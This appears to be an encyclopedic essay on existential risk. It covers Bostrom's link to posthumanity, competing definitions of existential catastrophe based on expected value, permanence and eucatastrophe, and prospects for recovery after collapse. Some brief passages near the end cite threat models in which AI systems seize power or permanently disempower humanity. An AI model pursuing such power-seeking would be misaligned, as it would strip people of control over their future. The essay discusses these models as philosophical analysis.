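# Existential Risk and the Transition from Human to Posthuman Society

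## What posthuman society means and how it became linked to existential risk

An existential risk is, roughly, a danger that could end intelligent life that began on Earth or permanently destroy most of what it might have achieved. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the concept in *Existential Risks* (2002), where he argued that technologies such as machine intelligence and molecular nanotechnology may turn human society into a "posthuman" one. In his view, people understand the dynamics of that transition poorly and most need to know where it could go "terminally wrong".

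Bostrom links the study of human extinction to posthumanity for two reasons. The empirical reason is that the gravest dangers on his list come from technologies that nobody has yet built, and these are largely the technologies that would make people posthuman. The conceptual reason is that he measures loss by the potential of Earth-originating intelligent life, and he considers the chance to become posthuman a large part of that potential. Humanity could therefore survive indefinitely at roughly its present level and still, in his classification, have suffered an existential catastrophe. A reader with no wish to become posthuman can accept that the technologies are dangerous, but the further claim that remaining human forever would be a catastrophe is much more contested.

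### The meaning of "posthuman"

A footnote to the 2002 paper defines posthumanity as a society of technologically highly enhanced beings, with much greater intellectual and physical capacities and much longer lives, which "we might one day be able to become". Bostrom (2003) dropped this link to present people in the *Transhumanist FAQ*, an introduction to the movement that favours such enhancement. The FAQ defines a posthuman as any possible future being whose basic capacities so far exceed ours that it is no longer unambiguously human. This could be a heavily augmented person or a wholly artificial intelligence. Under this wider definition, a society of machines that outlived its human builders would be posthuman even if no human had become posthuman.

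Bostrom (2009), in *The Future of Humanity*, tried to be more definite. A posthuman condition, in that paper, is one with at least one of these features:

- a population of more than a trillion;
- a life expectancy of more than 500 years;
- cognitive capacities, in a large part of the population, more than two standard deviations above the present human maximum;
- nearly complete control over sensory input, for most people most of the time;
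- psychological suffering so reduced that it is rare;
- any other change as large or as profound as one of these.

Any one item on the list is enough, so even a trillion people with minds and bodies exactly like ours would live in a posthuman condition. Bostrom accepts this, saying that the definition does not require any direct change to human nature. A cure for ageing might also be enough by itself, since he estimates that people who kept the mortality rate of a 20-year-old would live for about a thousand years on average. He concedes that the list is vague and arbitrary, and the final item leaves it open-ended. The list mainly shows how large a change he has in mind. The definition is neutral on whether the change would be good, and he warns in the same paper against assuming that greater technological capability makes things go better.

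Scholars in the humanities often use "posthumanism" differently, to mean a critique of the idea that humans are self-contained rational subjects, separate from animals, machines and their surroundings. Someone can accept this critique without expecting human bodies to change, and the *FAQ* rejects the suggestion that people could become posthuman by changing how they think of themselves.

### Four technologies

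Genetic enhancement is the closest to existing practice. In somatic gene therapy, doctors typically use a virus to carry genetic material into a patient's body cells, and the patient's children do not inherit the changes. Germ-line changes, made in sperm, eggs or early embryos, can pass to later generations. Nearly every human trait, including intelligence and temperament, has some genetic component, so parents could in principle shift the whole range of human abilities. But most of these traits depend on many genes, which makes them much harder targets than single-gene diseases.

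Molecular nanotechnology, which Eric Drexler described in *Engines of Creation* (1986), is a proposed way to build objects to atomic specification. Its central device, the assembler, would use tiny computer-controlled robotic arms to position reactive molecules so that each chemical bond formed in the chosen place. Ribosomes in living cells already do something similar when they build proteins. An assembler able to make almost any stable structure could also make another assembler, so manufacturers could produce them in huge numbers. Control at this scale might let doctors repair bodies cell by cell and remove the causes of ageing.

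Researchers disagree about whether anyone can build such a device. The chemist Richard Smalley maintained that non-biological assemblers are impossible. Bostrom (2005), in *A History of Transhumanist Thought*, replied that no published technical critique had found a significant flaw in Drexler's reasoning, though he granted that little of the research then called nanotechnology fitted Drexler's vision. The lack of a refutation is fairly weak evidence that the device can be built, since it exists only in theory.

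Uploading would move a mind to a computer. Technicians would scan a brain in enough detail to recover its network of neurons, combine this map with models of how each type of neuron behaves, and run the combined model on a powerful computer. If it worked, the person's memory and personality would continue as software. An upload would not age. On fast hardware it might live through a year of experience in an hour, as Bostrom noted in a shorter article, also called *The Future of Humanity*. The greatest change might come from copying. Raising and educating a human adult takes about two decades, but copying an upload would take minutes or hours, and the copy would start with all the original's skills. Uploading could therefore satisfy several conditions on the 2009 list at once. Transhumanists themselves disagree about whether the upload would be conscious and whether the original person would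 have survived.

Superintelligence is an intellect that greatly exceeds the best human minds in practically every field. It could lead to a posthuman society by developing the other three technologies much faster than people would, or artificial minds could make up that society themselves. In 1965, the statistician I. J. Good gave the standard argument that superintelligence could arrive suddenly. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that surpassed people in all intellectual activities could design a better machine, which could then design an even better one. This feedback doesn't guarantee runaway growth, because designers make the easiest improvements first. Bostrom observed that growth runs away only if intelligence rises faster than the difficulty of each further improvement.

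The capabilities that make these technologies attractive also make them dangerous. If an assembler can be built to copy itself in a factory, a similar one might be built that copies itself in the wild and consumes the biosphere. A laboratory that can edit genes to cure disease can also alter a virus so that it spreads disease.

### The origins of the 2002 paper

People feared human extinction long before they linked it to a posthuman future. *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life* (Beard and Torres, 2024), a history of the study of existential risk, traces this fear through nineteenth-century fiction such as Mary Shelley's *The Last Man* (1826) to the scientists who campaigned against nuclear weapons. In 1955 Bertrand Russell, Albert Einstein and others warned, without reference to a posthuman future, that a war with hydrogen bombs might put an end to the human race.

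That picture came from transhumanism, the movement that wants to use technology to eliminate ageing and greatly enhance human capacities. The biochemist J. B. S. Haldane had predicted in 1923 that people would control their own genetics and become healthier and cleverer as a result, and the biologist Julian Huxley used the word "transhumanism" in 1957. Bostrom, a theorist of the movement, also helped organise it. He and the philosopher David Pearce founded the World Transhumanist Association in 1998, and the 2002 paper appeared in the journal the association had started. The movement considered dangers early. In July 1998, while members were still drafting the first *FAQ*, Bostrom (1998), in a mailing-list post headed *FAQ*, added questions about dangers and superintelligence that another participant had suggested.

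The philosopher John Leslie was one of two other writers who supplied much of the material on catastrophe. His book *The End of the World* (1996) surveyed threats to human survival, from disease to experiments in high-energy physics. In *The end is nigh*, an article announcing the book, Leslie (1996) explained that he first put the risk of extinction within five centuries at about 5 per cent, then raised it to 40 per cent because of the doomsday argument. This is a disputed piece of statistical reasoning from our place in the sequence of all humans who will ever live. His review of threats such as nuclear weapons, engineered diseases and pollution supports only the lower figure, which he called a "guesstimate".

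Some artificial intelligence researchers had suggested that it might be good if computers replaced humanity altogether, since they would be happier and live longer. Leslie, who was not a transhumanist, counted this among the dangers because he thought it far from clear that a computer, however clever, would be conscious and have a life worth living.

Bill Joy, chief scientist at the computer company Sun Microsystems, brought the subject to a wide public with his essay "Why the future doesn't need us" in *Wired* magazine. The Register (2000) reported that his main concern was destructive self-replication arising from genetics, nanotechnology and robotics. Joy thought these technologies were more dangerous than twentieth-century weapons of mass destruction because people could develop them without facilities on the scale of a nuclear programme. In his acknowledgements, Bostrom thanks Leslie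 for comments and Joy for discussions.

Leslie had written about extinction. Bostrom's 2002 paper placed extinction in a new category with outcomes in which people or their successors survive but permanently lose most of what they could have had. He drew his idea of what they could have had from transhumanism, a connection critics have emphasized. The essay *Democratising Risk* traces the field to a "techno-utopian approach" based on transhumanism, total utilitarianism (the view that the best outcome contains the greatest sum of wellbeing) and strong longtermism, which gives overriding weight to the far future. The history supports the critics, at least on transhumanism. But the 1955 warning shows that the case against extinction does not depend on transhumanism. Bostrom's claim that survivors who never became posthuman would have suffered a comparable loss is more open to criticism.

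### Scope, intensity and probability

To mark off existential risks from lesser ones, Bostrom sorted risks by scope, meaning the size of the group in danger, and by intensity, meaning how badly each member of the group would fare. The grid in Bostrom's *Existential Risks* has six cells:

| Scope | Endurable | Terminal |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | Theft of your car | Death |
| Local | Recession in one country | Genocide |
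| Global | Thinning of the ozone layer | Existential risk |

Harm is "terminal" if it kills its victims or causes irreversible damage that radically reduces their chance of living the kind of life they aspire to. A life sentence or permanent severe brain injury is therefore terminal for a person, and permanent enslavement is terminal for a people. "Global" harm affects all of humankind and its successors.

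An existential risk is both global and terminal. A tyranny of the Nazi kind that ruled the world for ten years would be global and horrible, but Bostrom classes it as endurable because humanity could eventually recover. A limited nuclear war between India and Pakistan might be terminal for the cities that were hit, but the rest of the world would go on. Only a disaster that is both global and terminal leaves nobody outside it to recover or rebuild. Societies usually learn to manage hazards by trial and error, but this does not work for existential risks because humanity may not recover from the first error. Bostrom adds that reducing existential risk benefits everyone, whether or not they have paid for it, so markets are likely to supply too little of it.

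The third dimension is probability, which Bostrom uses in the subjective sense of the best estimate one can make on present evidence. Before the first atomic test in 1945, some of the scientists worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Physicists now know that it could not have, but Bostrom still counts it as an existential risk because the people who had to decide could not yet rule it out.

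To combine the size of a loss with its probability, writers on existential risk usually turn to expected value. One multiplies the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adds the results:

*EV = p₁v₁ + p₂v₂ + … + pₙvₙ*

If some danger has a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing all 8 billion people alive, the expected loss is 8 million lives. A safety programme that halved that chance would save 4 million lives in expectation, four times as many as a health programme of the same cost that is certain to save 1 million. But the safety programme has only a 1 in 2,000 chance of making any difference. If it is chosen and makes none, the million people whom the health programme would have saved die. Whether expected values should guide such a choice is debatable, and becomes more so as the probabilities shrink and the stakes rise.

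The example also understates the stakes because it counts only people now alive. Bostrom points out that including future generations multiplies the harm by a further factor, whose size depends on whether and how steeply one discounts future benefits.

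## How existential catastrophe is defined

An existential risk is a risk of an existential catastrophe, so defining the risk requires saying which events count as existential catastrophes. An asteroid that killed everyone next year clearly would, and a recession clearly would not. Writers disagree about events that leave people alive, that leave a small chance of recovery, or that cause harm through a chain of unforeseeable accidents. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, the philosopher Hilary Greaves (2023) tests the main candidate definitions on such cases and tentatively prefers one based on expected value.

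### Extinction

The simplest definition equates existential catastrophe with the extinction of the human species. One of the two faults Greaves finds in this definition is that it doesn't require the extinction to be premature. Humanity will die out eventually, if only because the universe will run down until nothing can live in it, and a humanity that lasted as long as physics allows would have suffered no catastrophe. Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, calls such a late ending an existential success, provided humanity had by then realised a reasonably large part of its potential. He treats extinction as premature if it comes before technological maturity, the stage at which a civilisation has nearly all the productive power and control over nature that it could feasibly get.

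The other fault is the word "species". *Homo sapiens* might evolve or alter itself into a new species, and this need not be a loss if the descendants lived well. Bostrom therefore takes "humanity" to mean Earth-originating intelligent life, where "intelligent" means able to develop language, science, technology and cumulative culture. Greaves adds that the life should be sentient, since she thinks the special value of humans lies partly in their capacity for wellbeing. This life need not stay on Earth, because people who flourished on other planets would have lost nothing that matters. But an unrelated alien civilisation would not make up for the end of life from Earth. Her improved version is the premature extinction of Earth-originating, intelligent, sentient life. There is further dispute over which successors could replace humans without loss.

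A definition that counts only extinction leaves out too much. A nuclear war or pandemic might reduce humanity to a small population that lives at subsistence level and never rebuilds. A totalitarian regime might use advanced technology to rule the world permanently, or extreme climate change might permanently reduce the number of people the Earth can support. *Existential Risk and Existential Hope* (Cotton-Barratt and Ord, 2015) describes a regime whose mass surveillance makes rebellion impossible. It rules for thousands of years, until a supervolcano ruins agriculture and everyone dies. If only extinction counts, the eruption is the existential catastrophe, even though the regime did most of the damage when it secured its power.

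People also disagree about whether premature extinction would be very bad. Total utilitarians would normally count it as an enormous loss. This is less clear on "person-affecting" views, which hold, roughly, that an outcome is worse only if it is worse for somebody. People who give much more weight to suffering than to happiness, or who think that humans do more harm than good to other animals, might even prefer early extinction. Bostrom dealt with this in 2002 by implicitly assuming that being alive is no worse than not existing. By 2013 Bostrom counted every premature extinction as an existential catastrophe but denied that such catastrophes are bad by definition. One might be beneficial, for example, if it prevented a worse one that was otherwise certain.

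Greaves assumes that premature extinction would be enormously bad and defines an existential catastrophe as any event about as bad as that, or worse, whether or not anyone dies. This definition leaves open how to measure badness.

### Loss of actual value

One definition counts an event as an existential catastrophe if it actually causes the loss of a large fraction of the value of humanity's future. Greaves measures that value by how much better things will go than if humanity died out immediately and painlessly. This comparison gives "a large fraction" a meaning without requiring an absolute zero of value. It also excludes the value of anything that would exist in either case, such as the pleasures of aliens whom humans never meet.

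If a definition requires permanence, people can tell only in hindsight whether an event was an existential catastrophe. Suppose that a dictatorship takes over the world and looks certain to last. If it collapses after ten years, the takeover was never an existential catastrophe, even if it was reasonable to call it one at the time. People could still speak of existential risk, because they could estimate how likely a takeover was to be permanent.

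Unforeseeable consequences raise another problem for this definition. Greaves imagines helping somebody across a road. This slightly changes the person's day, which affects which people meet and which children they have, and a century later these effects bring a permanent totalitarian regime to power. Her help caused the loss of most of the future's value, so under this definition it was an existential catastrophe. Greaves finds this verdict slightly strange but possibly correct, because nothing objectionable follows from it. Nobody could have foreseen the outcome, and refusing to help was just as likely to lead to disaster, so the definition gives no reason not to help.

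One way to avoid the verdict is to count only the harm contained in the event itself, such as the deaths in the Boxing Day tsunami. That rule would also exclude standard examples such as extinction and permanent tyranny, because most of the loss they cause comes in the ages that follow, outside any natural boundary of the event. It would be better to count only losses that were reasonably predictable, but if the definition depends on prediction, it is simpler to define the catastrophe by expected value.

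### Loss of expected value

In 2015, Cotton-Barratt and Ord defined an existential catastrophe as an event that causes the loss of a large fraction of expected value. They wanted to cover the case where a regime takes over and humanity has only a slight chance of ever escaping it. Bostrom's definitions require a permanent loss of potential, so it is unclear whether they include this case. It seems wrong to deny that the takeover is an existential catastrophe, because people have the same reasons to prevent it as any other. But if it is called one and humanity later escapes, the loss was not permanent. The expected value definition avoids this problem because the chance of escape is already part of the calculation.

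Greaves turns the idea into an inequality. Let *EV* be the expected value of the future as things stand, *EV(C)* its expected value on the supposition that some event C happens, and *EV(X)* its expected value on the supposition that humanity goes extinct immediately and painlessly. C is an existential catastrophe if

*EV − EV(C) > α × [EV − EV(X)]*

To count as an existential catastrophe, an event must remove more than a fraction α of the value that immediate, painless extinction would remove. Greaves suggests that α might be 90 per cent, though 50 per cent would also be reasonable. She accepts this vagueness because the concept itself is vague in the same way.

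Her version of the regime with a slight chance of escape is called *Dictatorship with narrow escape hatch*. A totalitarian government takes over the world, and its technology makes it very likely to last until humanity dies out, but there is about a 1 per cent chance that people will overthrow it. To put illustrative numbers on this, let a free future be worth 100, a future under the dictatorship 1, and extinction 0. Suppose also that a free future was certain before the takeover. Afterwards the expected value is

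*0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 100 = 1.99*

The takeover has removed 98.01 of the 100 units that extinction would have removed, so it is an existential catastrophe whether α is 50 or 90 per cent. If the chance of escape were 20 per cent, the expected value would be 20.8, and the loss of about 79 per cent would exceed the 50 per cent threshold but not the 90 per cent one. A world dictatorship that people had an even chance of overthrowing would meet neither threshold, so it would be terrible but not an existential catastrophe on this definition.

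Because the loss is measured as a fraction of the expected value that remains, humanity could suffer several existential catastrophes in a row. Cotton-Barratt and Ord say that later losing the last hope of escape would be a second catastrophe, since it destroys most of the remaining expected value. Whether it does depends on what life under the regime is worth. In the example, losing that hope lowers expected value from 1.99 to 1, a loss of just under half. If the dictatorship were worth only 0.1, the loss would be about 91 per cent. In either case, the second loss is around one unit out of the original hundred, much smaller than the first.

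The inequality also assumes that extinction would be a loss. Suppose the future has become so grim that its expected value is −10, while extinction is still worth 0. The right-hand side is then negative, so even an event that changes nothing, for which the left-hand side is zero, satisfies the condition. Greaves accepts that anyone who does not regard extinction as very bad will need a different benchmark.

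### Evidence of a catastrophe and its cause

An event can lower expectations about the future by making the future worse, or by revealing that it was already going to be worse than people thought. Greaves distinguishes the two with a case called *Secret lock-in*. A dictatorship takes over the world, and a resistance movement forms, hoping to overthrow it. Only the inner circle knows that powerful AI has made the regime impossible to remove. If the public later discovers this, its expectations fall sharply. But the catastrophe seems to have been the takeover rather than the discovery.

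Whether the definition agrees depends on how one calculates *EV(C)*. Suppose that before the discovery people reasonably put the chance of lock-in at 10 per cent, and that the future is worth 1 if the regime is locked in and 100 if they can overthrow it. The expected value is then 90.1. One method, conditioning, uses what people should believe once they learn that the event has happened. After the discovery they should be almost certain of lock-in, so the expected value drops to about 1 and the discovery is itself an existential catastrophe by this method.

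Greaves prefers a method called counterfactual imaging, which asks what the event would change. One takes each way the world might be and asks what would follow there if evidence of lock-in came out. Where the regime is locked in, it stays locked in. Where it is not, the evidence is misleading, and people can still overthrow it. The evidence does not make lock-in any more likely, so its chance stays at 10 per cent, the expected value stays at 90.1, and the discovery is no catastrophe. (If the misleading evidence persuaded the resistance to give up, that would be a real effect, and imaging would count it.)

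Similarly, a falling barometer is evidence of a storm, but breaking the barometer doesn't affect the weather. The distinction also matters in Newcomb's problem, a puzzle in decision theory where taking only one of two boxes is strong evidence that a predictor has already put a fortune in it, but doesn't cause the fortune to be there. Greaves does not think that *Secret lock-in* refutes the conditioning version outright. Even if the discovery counted as a catastrophe, people would have no reason to try to prevent it, because whatever made bad news less likely would also make good news less likely. She just prefers to say that the discovery is evidence of a catastrophe without being one.

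Imaging also helps with an objection that Carlsmith (2021) raises in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* against definitions based on subjective expected value. If astronomers found that the universe is much smaller than they had thought, the expected value of the future might fall steeply, and the discovery would count as an existential catastrophe under these definitions. Imaging avoids this result because the discovery does not change the size of the universe, so the probability of each possible size stays the same.

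The definition must also specify which probabilities count. Greaves uses evidential probabilities, meaning the degree to which a given body of evidence supports a claim, even if people find that degree hard to work out. People's actual confidence in the future would be a poor measure, because extinction would leave nobody whose confidence could fall, and a person who became gloomy after a bad day would not have lived through an existential catastrophe. The drawback of evidential probabilities is that evidence changes. If everyone has known since 2010 that a permanent dictatorship took over that year, then supposing in 2023 that it did so doesn't change the probabilities, and the takeover no longer seems to qualify as an existential catastrophe. Greaves replies that the takeover can be judged by the evidence people had before it happened. She adds that philosophers of science face a similar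 puzzle over how facts that scientists already know can support a new theory.

Cotton-Barratt and Ord have objective probabilities in mind instead. These would handle *Secret lock-in* easily, since the discovery does not alter the regime's real chance of lasting. But they would have to be everyday chances, as when John F. Kennedy put the chance of all-out nuclear war in the Cuban Missile Crisis somewhere between one in three and even. They cannot be the probabilities of fundamental physics, because if physics is deterministic, the actual future had a probability of 1 all along, and no event could change its expected value. Everyday chances might differ depending on whether one describes the world in terms of biology, psychology or political science. Greaves finds this an unhelpful complication, though she thinks a reasonable person could accept it.

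### Loss of potential

Most writers define existential catastrophe by the loss of potential. The 2002 paper referred to outcomes that "permanently and drastically curtail" the potential of Earth-originating intelligent life, and the 2013 paper specified its "potential for desirable future development". In *The precipice* (2020), Toby Ord defines existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. He does not mention extinction separately, because an extinct humanity has no potential left. In his account, humanity loses its potential when it is locked into a bad set of futures, which may contain no people, no civilisation, or a civilisation in some terrible form.

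The word "desirable" matters in the 2013 version. In *If Now Isn't the Most Influential Time Ever, When Is?*, a review of Ord's book, Maheshwari points out that the futures open to humanity include ones full of genocide and mass suffering. If "potential" covers all of these futures, then preventing those horrors would be part of what makes extinction bad. She suggests that Ord could count only the good futures, or speak of humanity's failure to fulfil its positive potential.

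That still doesn't turn a range of futures into an amount that an event could reduce. As Carlsmith notes, Ord deliberately leaves this open, though he mentions some possibilities in a footnote. The dictatorship with the narrow escape hatch gives very different results on the three readings that Greaves considers:

| What "potential" measures | Before the takeover | After the takeover |
|---|---|---|
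| The best future still possible | 100 | 100 |
| The expected value of the future | 100 | 1.99 |
| Its expected value if humanity acted as well as possible | 100 | Close to 100 |

If potential is the value of the best future that remains possible, the takeover does not reduce it. People might still overthrow the regime, and the free future that would follow is worth as much as before. This holds even if the chance of escape is one in a billion, because any future with a nonzero probability counts in full. Greaves doubts that the probability ever reaches zero. Even after extinction, a quantum fluctuation could in principle reassemble humanity atom by atom. So perhaps nothing, including extinction, could be an existential catastrophe on this reading.

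Carlsmith roughly limits the definition to realistic futures, describing an existential catastrophe as a drastic reduction in the value of the paths along which civilisation "could realistically develop". This requires a cut-off for how likely a future must be, which gives arbitrary results. If the cut-off is 2 per cent, the takeover reduces humanity's potential from 100 to 1, but if it is half a per cent, the takeover has no effect. Expected value needs no cut-off because it weights each future by its probability.

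It also doesn't help to ask how well things would go if humanity followed the best possible policy. The dictators are part of humanity, and the best policy would presumably have them step down. Carlsmith observes that good futures remain "open" to them only in the sense that jumping out of a window is open to him. Greaves objects that many of the feared outcomes are catastrophes precisely because nobody expects people to act well in them. Assuming ideal behaviour excludes those outcomes.

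Greaves concludes that potential, properly understood, is expected value, and that the plainer term would be less confusing. The argument against defining it as the value of the best possible future seems decisive, because under that definition humanity loses no potential even when permanent tyranny is nearly certain.

The word "potential" can still suggest a comparison with the most optimistic future humanity could reach. Cotton-Barratt and Ord observe that Bostrom makes this comparison, whereas a definition based on expected value uses humanity's present prospects as the baseline. This affects the claim that remaining human forever would be a catastrophe. Suppose that a permanently human future is worth 1 and a flourishing posthuman one 100. If humanity had a 90 per cent chance of the posthuman future, an event that closed it off would remove 89.1 of 90.1 units of expected value. If the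 chance was 1 per cent, the same event would remove 0.99 of 1.99 units, just under half. So on the expected-value definition, whether the event is a catastrophe depends on how likely the posthuman future was as well as on how good it would have been.

### Permanence

Bostrom's definitions require the loss to be permanent, but a definition based on expected value alone does not. Greaves shows the difference with a deliberately unrealistic case, *Short-lived astronomical suffering*. In this century, a powerful sadist creates an astronomical number of people and tortures them throughout their lives. The victims have no descendants, the sadist dies, and life returns to normal after 2200. If there are enough victims, their suffering could lower the expected value of the future as much as extinction would, say from 100 to 0. The expected-value definition would then count this as an existential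 catastrophe, although people in 2201 still have almost all of humanity's future ahead of them.

A permanence clause excludes the case of the sadist. It requires that, at every later date, a large fraction of the value from that date onwards is missing. This is always true after extinction but soon stops being true after the sadist's death. Greaves favours the clause on practical grounds, because none of the dangers that worry people in the real world consists of a huge but brief spike of suffering, and a narrower definition keeps attention on the cases that matter. However, the clause leaves out an event as bad as extinction. She prefers to define an existential catastrophe as an event that brings about the permanent loss of a large fraction of humanity's expected value, using evidential probabilities and counterfactual imaging.

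In this clause, "permanent" fits the rest of her definition best if it describes how long the loss can be expected to last, given the evidence at the time. Requiring certainty that the loss is permanent would bring back the problem with the escape hatch.

### Existential eucatastrophe

An event might also multiply the future's expected value instead of destroying most of it. Cotton-Barratt and Ord call this an existential eucatastrophe, borrowing J. R. R. Tolkien's word for the sudden happy turn in a fairy tale, and they call the chance of one "existential hope". Greaves requires the gain to be comparable to, or greater than, the future's entire prior expected value. An escape from the dictatorship would easily qualify, since it would raise expected value from 1.99 to 100. One can then call the takeover an existential catastrophe and the escape a eucatastrophe, without having to deny in hindsight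 how serious the takeover was.

The origin of life and the rise of intelligence may have been eucatastrophes, if they were unlikely beforehand. Greaves lists space settlement, human enhancement and friendly advanced AI as possible future examples.

Pursuing a eucatastrophe and preventing a catastrophe are often the same activity. Suppose a technological transition has an even chance of success, and that success is worth 100, failure 10 and extinction 0. The expected value is 55. Success would add 45 and failure would remove 45, so making success more likely both reduces existential risk and increases existential hope. The gain and loss are no longer equal when one outcome is nearly certain. If success has a 99 per cent chance, the expected value is 99.1, so failure would remove 89.1 while success would add only 0.9.

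The ordinary meaning of "event" also limits the symmetry. The first self-sufficient settlement on another planet would be an event, but it is odd to call humanity's failure ever to build one an event, let alone a catastrophe. Greaves leaves open whether people could do much to bring about any plausible eucatastrophe.

### The dispute over the word "existential"

Many of these outcomes would leave people alive, so critics think "existential" is the wrong word. Arepo (2022), in *Longtermist (especially x-risk) terminology has biasing assumptions*, objects that the term could cover a civilisation that lasts until the end of the universe but has much less wellbeing than it might have had. It could even cover people who live happily on Earth until the sun dies and never notice that anything has gone wrong. Arepo argues that using a single term conflates how long civilisation lasts with how good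 life in it will be.

Greaves has some sympathy with the complaint about the word "existential", but she thinks it shows at most that the broader concept ideally needs another name, and that the concept would still need a definition. She also suggests that the broader concept does concern the existence of something, namely a flourishing future for humanity. This defends the concept but does little to stop listeners from taking "existential risk" to mean everyone dying. Cotton-Barratt and Ord suggest saying "extinction risk" whenever that is what is meant.

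Arepo also objects to the word "unrecoverable". If it means only that recovery is unlikely, no sharp line separates recoverable setbacks from unrecoverable ones, because many setbacks make success somewhat less likely. This is true, as the choice of α shows. It is a reason not to treat the category as a natural boundary, but people can still use a vague term for the worst losses.

### Separate outcomes in recent work on AI

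Some recent writers on AI divide the category into separate outcomes. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, distinguish three:

- human extinction, when no member of *Homo sapiens* is alive;
- irreversible civilisational collapse, when people may survive but have permanently lost the capacity to sustain or rebuild a viable civilisation;
- permanent human disempowerment, when humanity has lost meaningful influence over the direction of civilisation and every realistic means of regaining it, perhaps while remaining prosperous.

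The division makes it harder to mistake evidence for one outcome for evidence for another. An AI system could wreck the world economy without killing a widely scattered human population, so anyone arguing that it would cause extinction has to explain how the survivors would die. The outcomes can overlap, so one cannot simply add their probabilities. The biological definition of extinction also raises the difficulty about species again. Sienicki and Sienicki assume that, in the scenarios they study, the end of *Homo sapiens* would also end humanity's prospects, and they accept that the classification would need revision if successors could carry those prospects on.

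Loss of human agency is the least settled of the three. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) treats the slow erosion of human influence over society as a possible existential catastrophe, even without a sudden event. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), who grade losses of control over AI by severity and persistence, leave disempowerment out of scope because it is so uncertain. Their most severe grade, "strict" loss of control, covers maximally severe and permanent events such as extinction. By contrast, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, gives loss of human agency and autonomy its own category. That category includes cases where people feel disempowered or their thinking weakens because they delegate too much to AI, and much of this could be harmful without depriving humanity of most of its future.

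Carlsmith separates the question of what would happen from the question of whether it would be bad. He first argues that AI systems would permanently disempower nearly all of humanity, then states in a separate premise that this would be an existential catastrophe. Someone who expected the systems to create a good future could accept the prediction but reject the premise.

Sienicki and Sienicki also insist that a low estimated chance of recovery does not make a collapse irreversible. By that standard, the dictatorship with a 1 per cent chance of escape has not yet reached a permanent endpoint, whereas under the expected-value definition the existential catastrophe happened on the day of the takeover. The results differ because Sienicki and Sienicki classify humanity's final outcome, while Greaves classifies how an event changes humanity's prospects.

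## What makes a loss permanent

Extinction is permanent, but the survivors of a collapse might rebuild, and people living under a tyranny might overthrow it. To call a collapse or tyranny an existential catastrophe is therefore to predict that recovery will not happen, or is very unlikely. This prediction usually rests on the claim that survivors would lack the means to rebuild or that people in power would be able to prevent change.

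Another civilisation might arise even if humans went extinct. In *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay for the research group Forethought, the philosopher William MacAskill guesses that if humans died out but most other mammals survived, another species would more likely than not build a civilisation while the Earth remained habitable. If none did, he sees about an even chance that aliens would eventually settle this part of the cosmos. If both chances were one half, the region would stay empty in a quarter of cases. Preventing extinction would then be worth about 75 per cent less than it first appears, provided the replacements were as good as humanity. Bostrom is more doubtful, because many disasters that killed every human would also kill the great apes, and a species could evolve intelligence without the other qualities that people have reason to value.

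### Collapse without recovery

Bostrom thinks it reasonable to expect that people would eventually rebuild civilisation even after a global nuclear war, so a prediction of permanent collapse needs an account of why they would fail. One possibility is that the survivors would die out. The researcher Luisa Rodriguez (2020) judged how likely this would be within about a generation of three catastrophes, starting from a population of 8 billion:

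| Share killed | Survivors | Other damage | Extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 billion | No major damage to infrastructure or climate | Exceedingly unlikely |
| 90% | 800 million | Major damage, with severe climate change such as a nuclear winter | Very unlikely |
| 99.99% | 800,000 | Extensive damage, with temporary climate change | Fairly unlikely |

Rodriguez's best guess is that extinction becomes more likely than not once the number of survivors falls to somewhere between 80,000 and 8,000, or at a higher number if the environment is badly damaged. Leftover food and goods would keep people alive while they learned to farm and fish, and between one and two billion people already live by subsistence farming. A population of 100 to 1,000, with enough of each sex, might be able to repopulate the Earth. As evidence on the other side, Rodriguez considers the Franklin expedition, in which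 more than a hundred men died in the Arctic because they didn't know how to hunt there, while the local Inuit thrived.

Much of her optimism comes from the way survivors would be scattered. Suppose that 8 million people remain in 800 groups of 10,000, and that each group has a 99 per cent chance of dying out. If their fates are independent, the chance that all of them die out is

*0.99⁸⁰⁰ ≈ 0.0003*

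or about 1 in 3,000. With 80 groups of 100,000 the chance would be 45 per cent, but it is harder to believe that groups of that size would nearly always fail. The weak point is independence, as Rodriguez acknowledges. If there is a 10 per cent chance of a winter so severe that no group can survive it, the chance of extinction is at least 10 per cent, however many groups there are.

Scattering also makes rebuilding harder. A small, isolated group may lose a skill when the few people who have mastered it die. The anthropologist W. H. R. Rivers reported in 1912 that the people of the Torres Islands, in what is now Vanuatu, had lost the art of building seagoing canoes. Humanity could therefore survive in small groups for a very long time without recovering.

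The usual argument that a collapsed civilisation would never industrialise again is that the first industrial revolution ran on easily accessible coal and metal, and people have since used up much of both. A later civilisation could not start in the same way, as Jehn (2024) points out in *How long until recovery after collapse*. But Ord argues in *The Precipice* that recovery has probably become easier. Reforging iron from old railings takes less work than smelting it from ore, and abandoned mines would give survivors better access to coal than anyone had in the eighteenth century.

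Ord's reply is more convincing about metal than about fuel. A ruined city contains iron, copper and aluminium that people have already extracted and purified. Iron that rusts becomes iron oxide, the main constituent of rich iron ores. But burned coal is gone, and much of what remains lies in deep mines that would flood without pumps. Survivors could make steel with charcoal and drive machines with wind and water, but charcoal needs land that could otherwise grow food. Britain, the only country to have industrialised without an earlier example to copy, had plentiful coal. We cannot tell from one case whether a lack of coal would slow a second industrial revolution or prevent it.

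Survivors would have a great advantage in knowledge. Some libraries would escape almost any disaster, and people could take old machines apart to learn how they worked. They would also know what was possible. Jehn notes that Europeans could have built wheelbarrows long before they did, but nobody had the idea. A surviving example isn't always enough, though. European builders largely lost the Roman technique of making concrete for centuries, even though the Pantheon was still standing in Rome.

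Jehn estimates that going from hunting and gathering to a modern industrial society would take about 5,000 years, with a range of 3,400 to 8,500. He adds together three stages:

- about 2,000 years to establish agriculture, based partly on a study by Riris and colleagues of population declines over the past 30,000 years, most of which took 100 to 500 years to reverse and the longest 2,000;
- about 2,500 years to reach pre-industrial complexity, the typical period of growth that Wand and Hoyer found in 23 historical series from different regions;
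- about 500 years to industrialise, judged from the falling share of workers in farming.

China did most of its industrializing in about 50 years, but it could copy countries that were already industrial. After a global collapse there would be no such countries, although surviving books might partly replace them.

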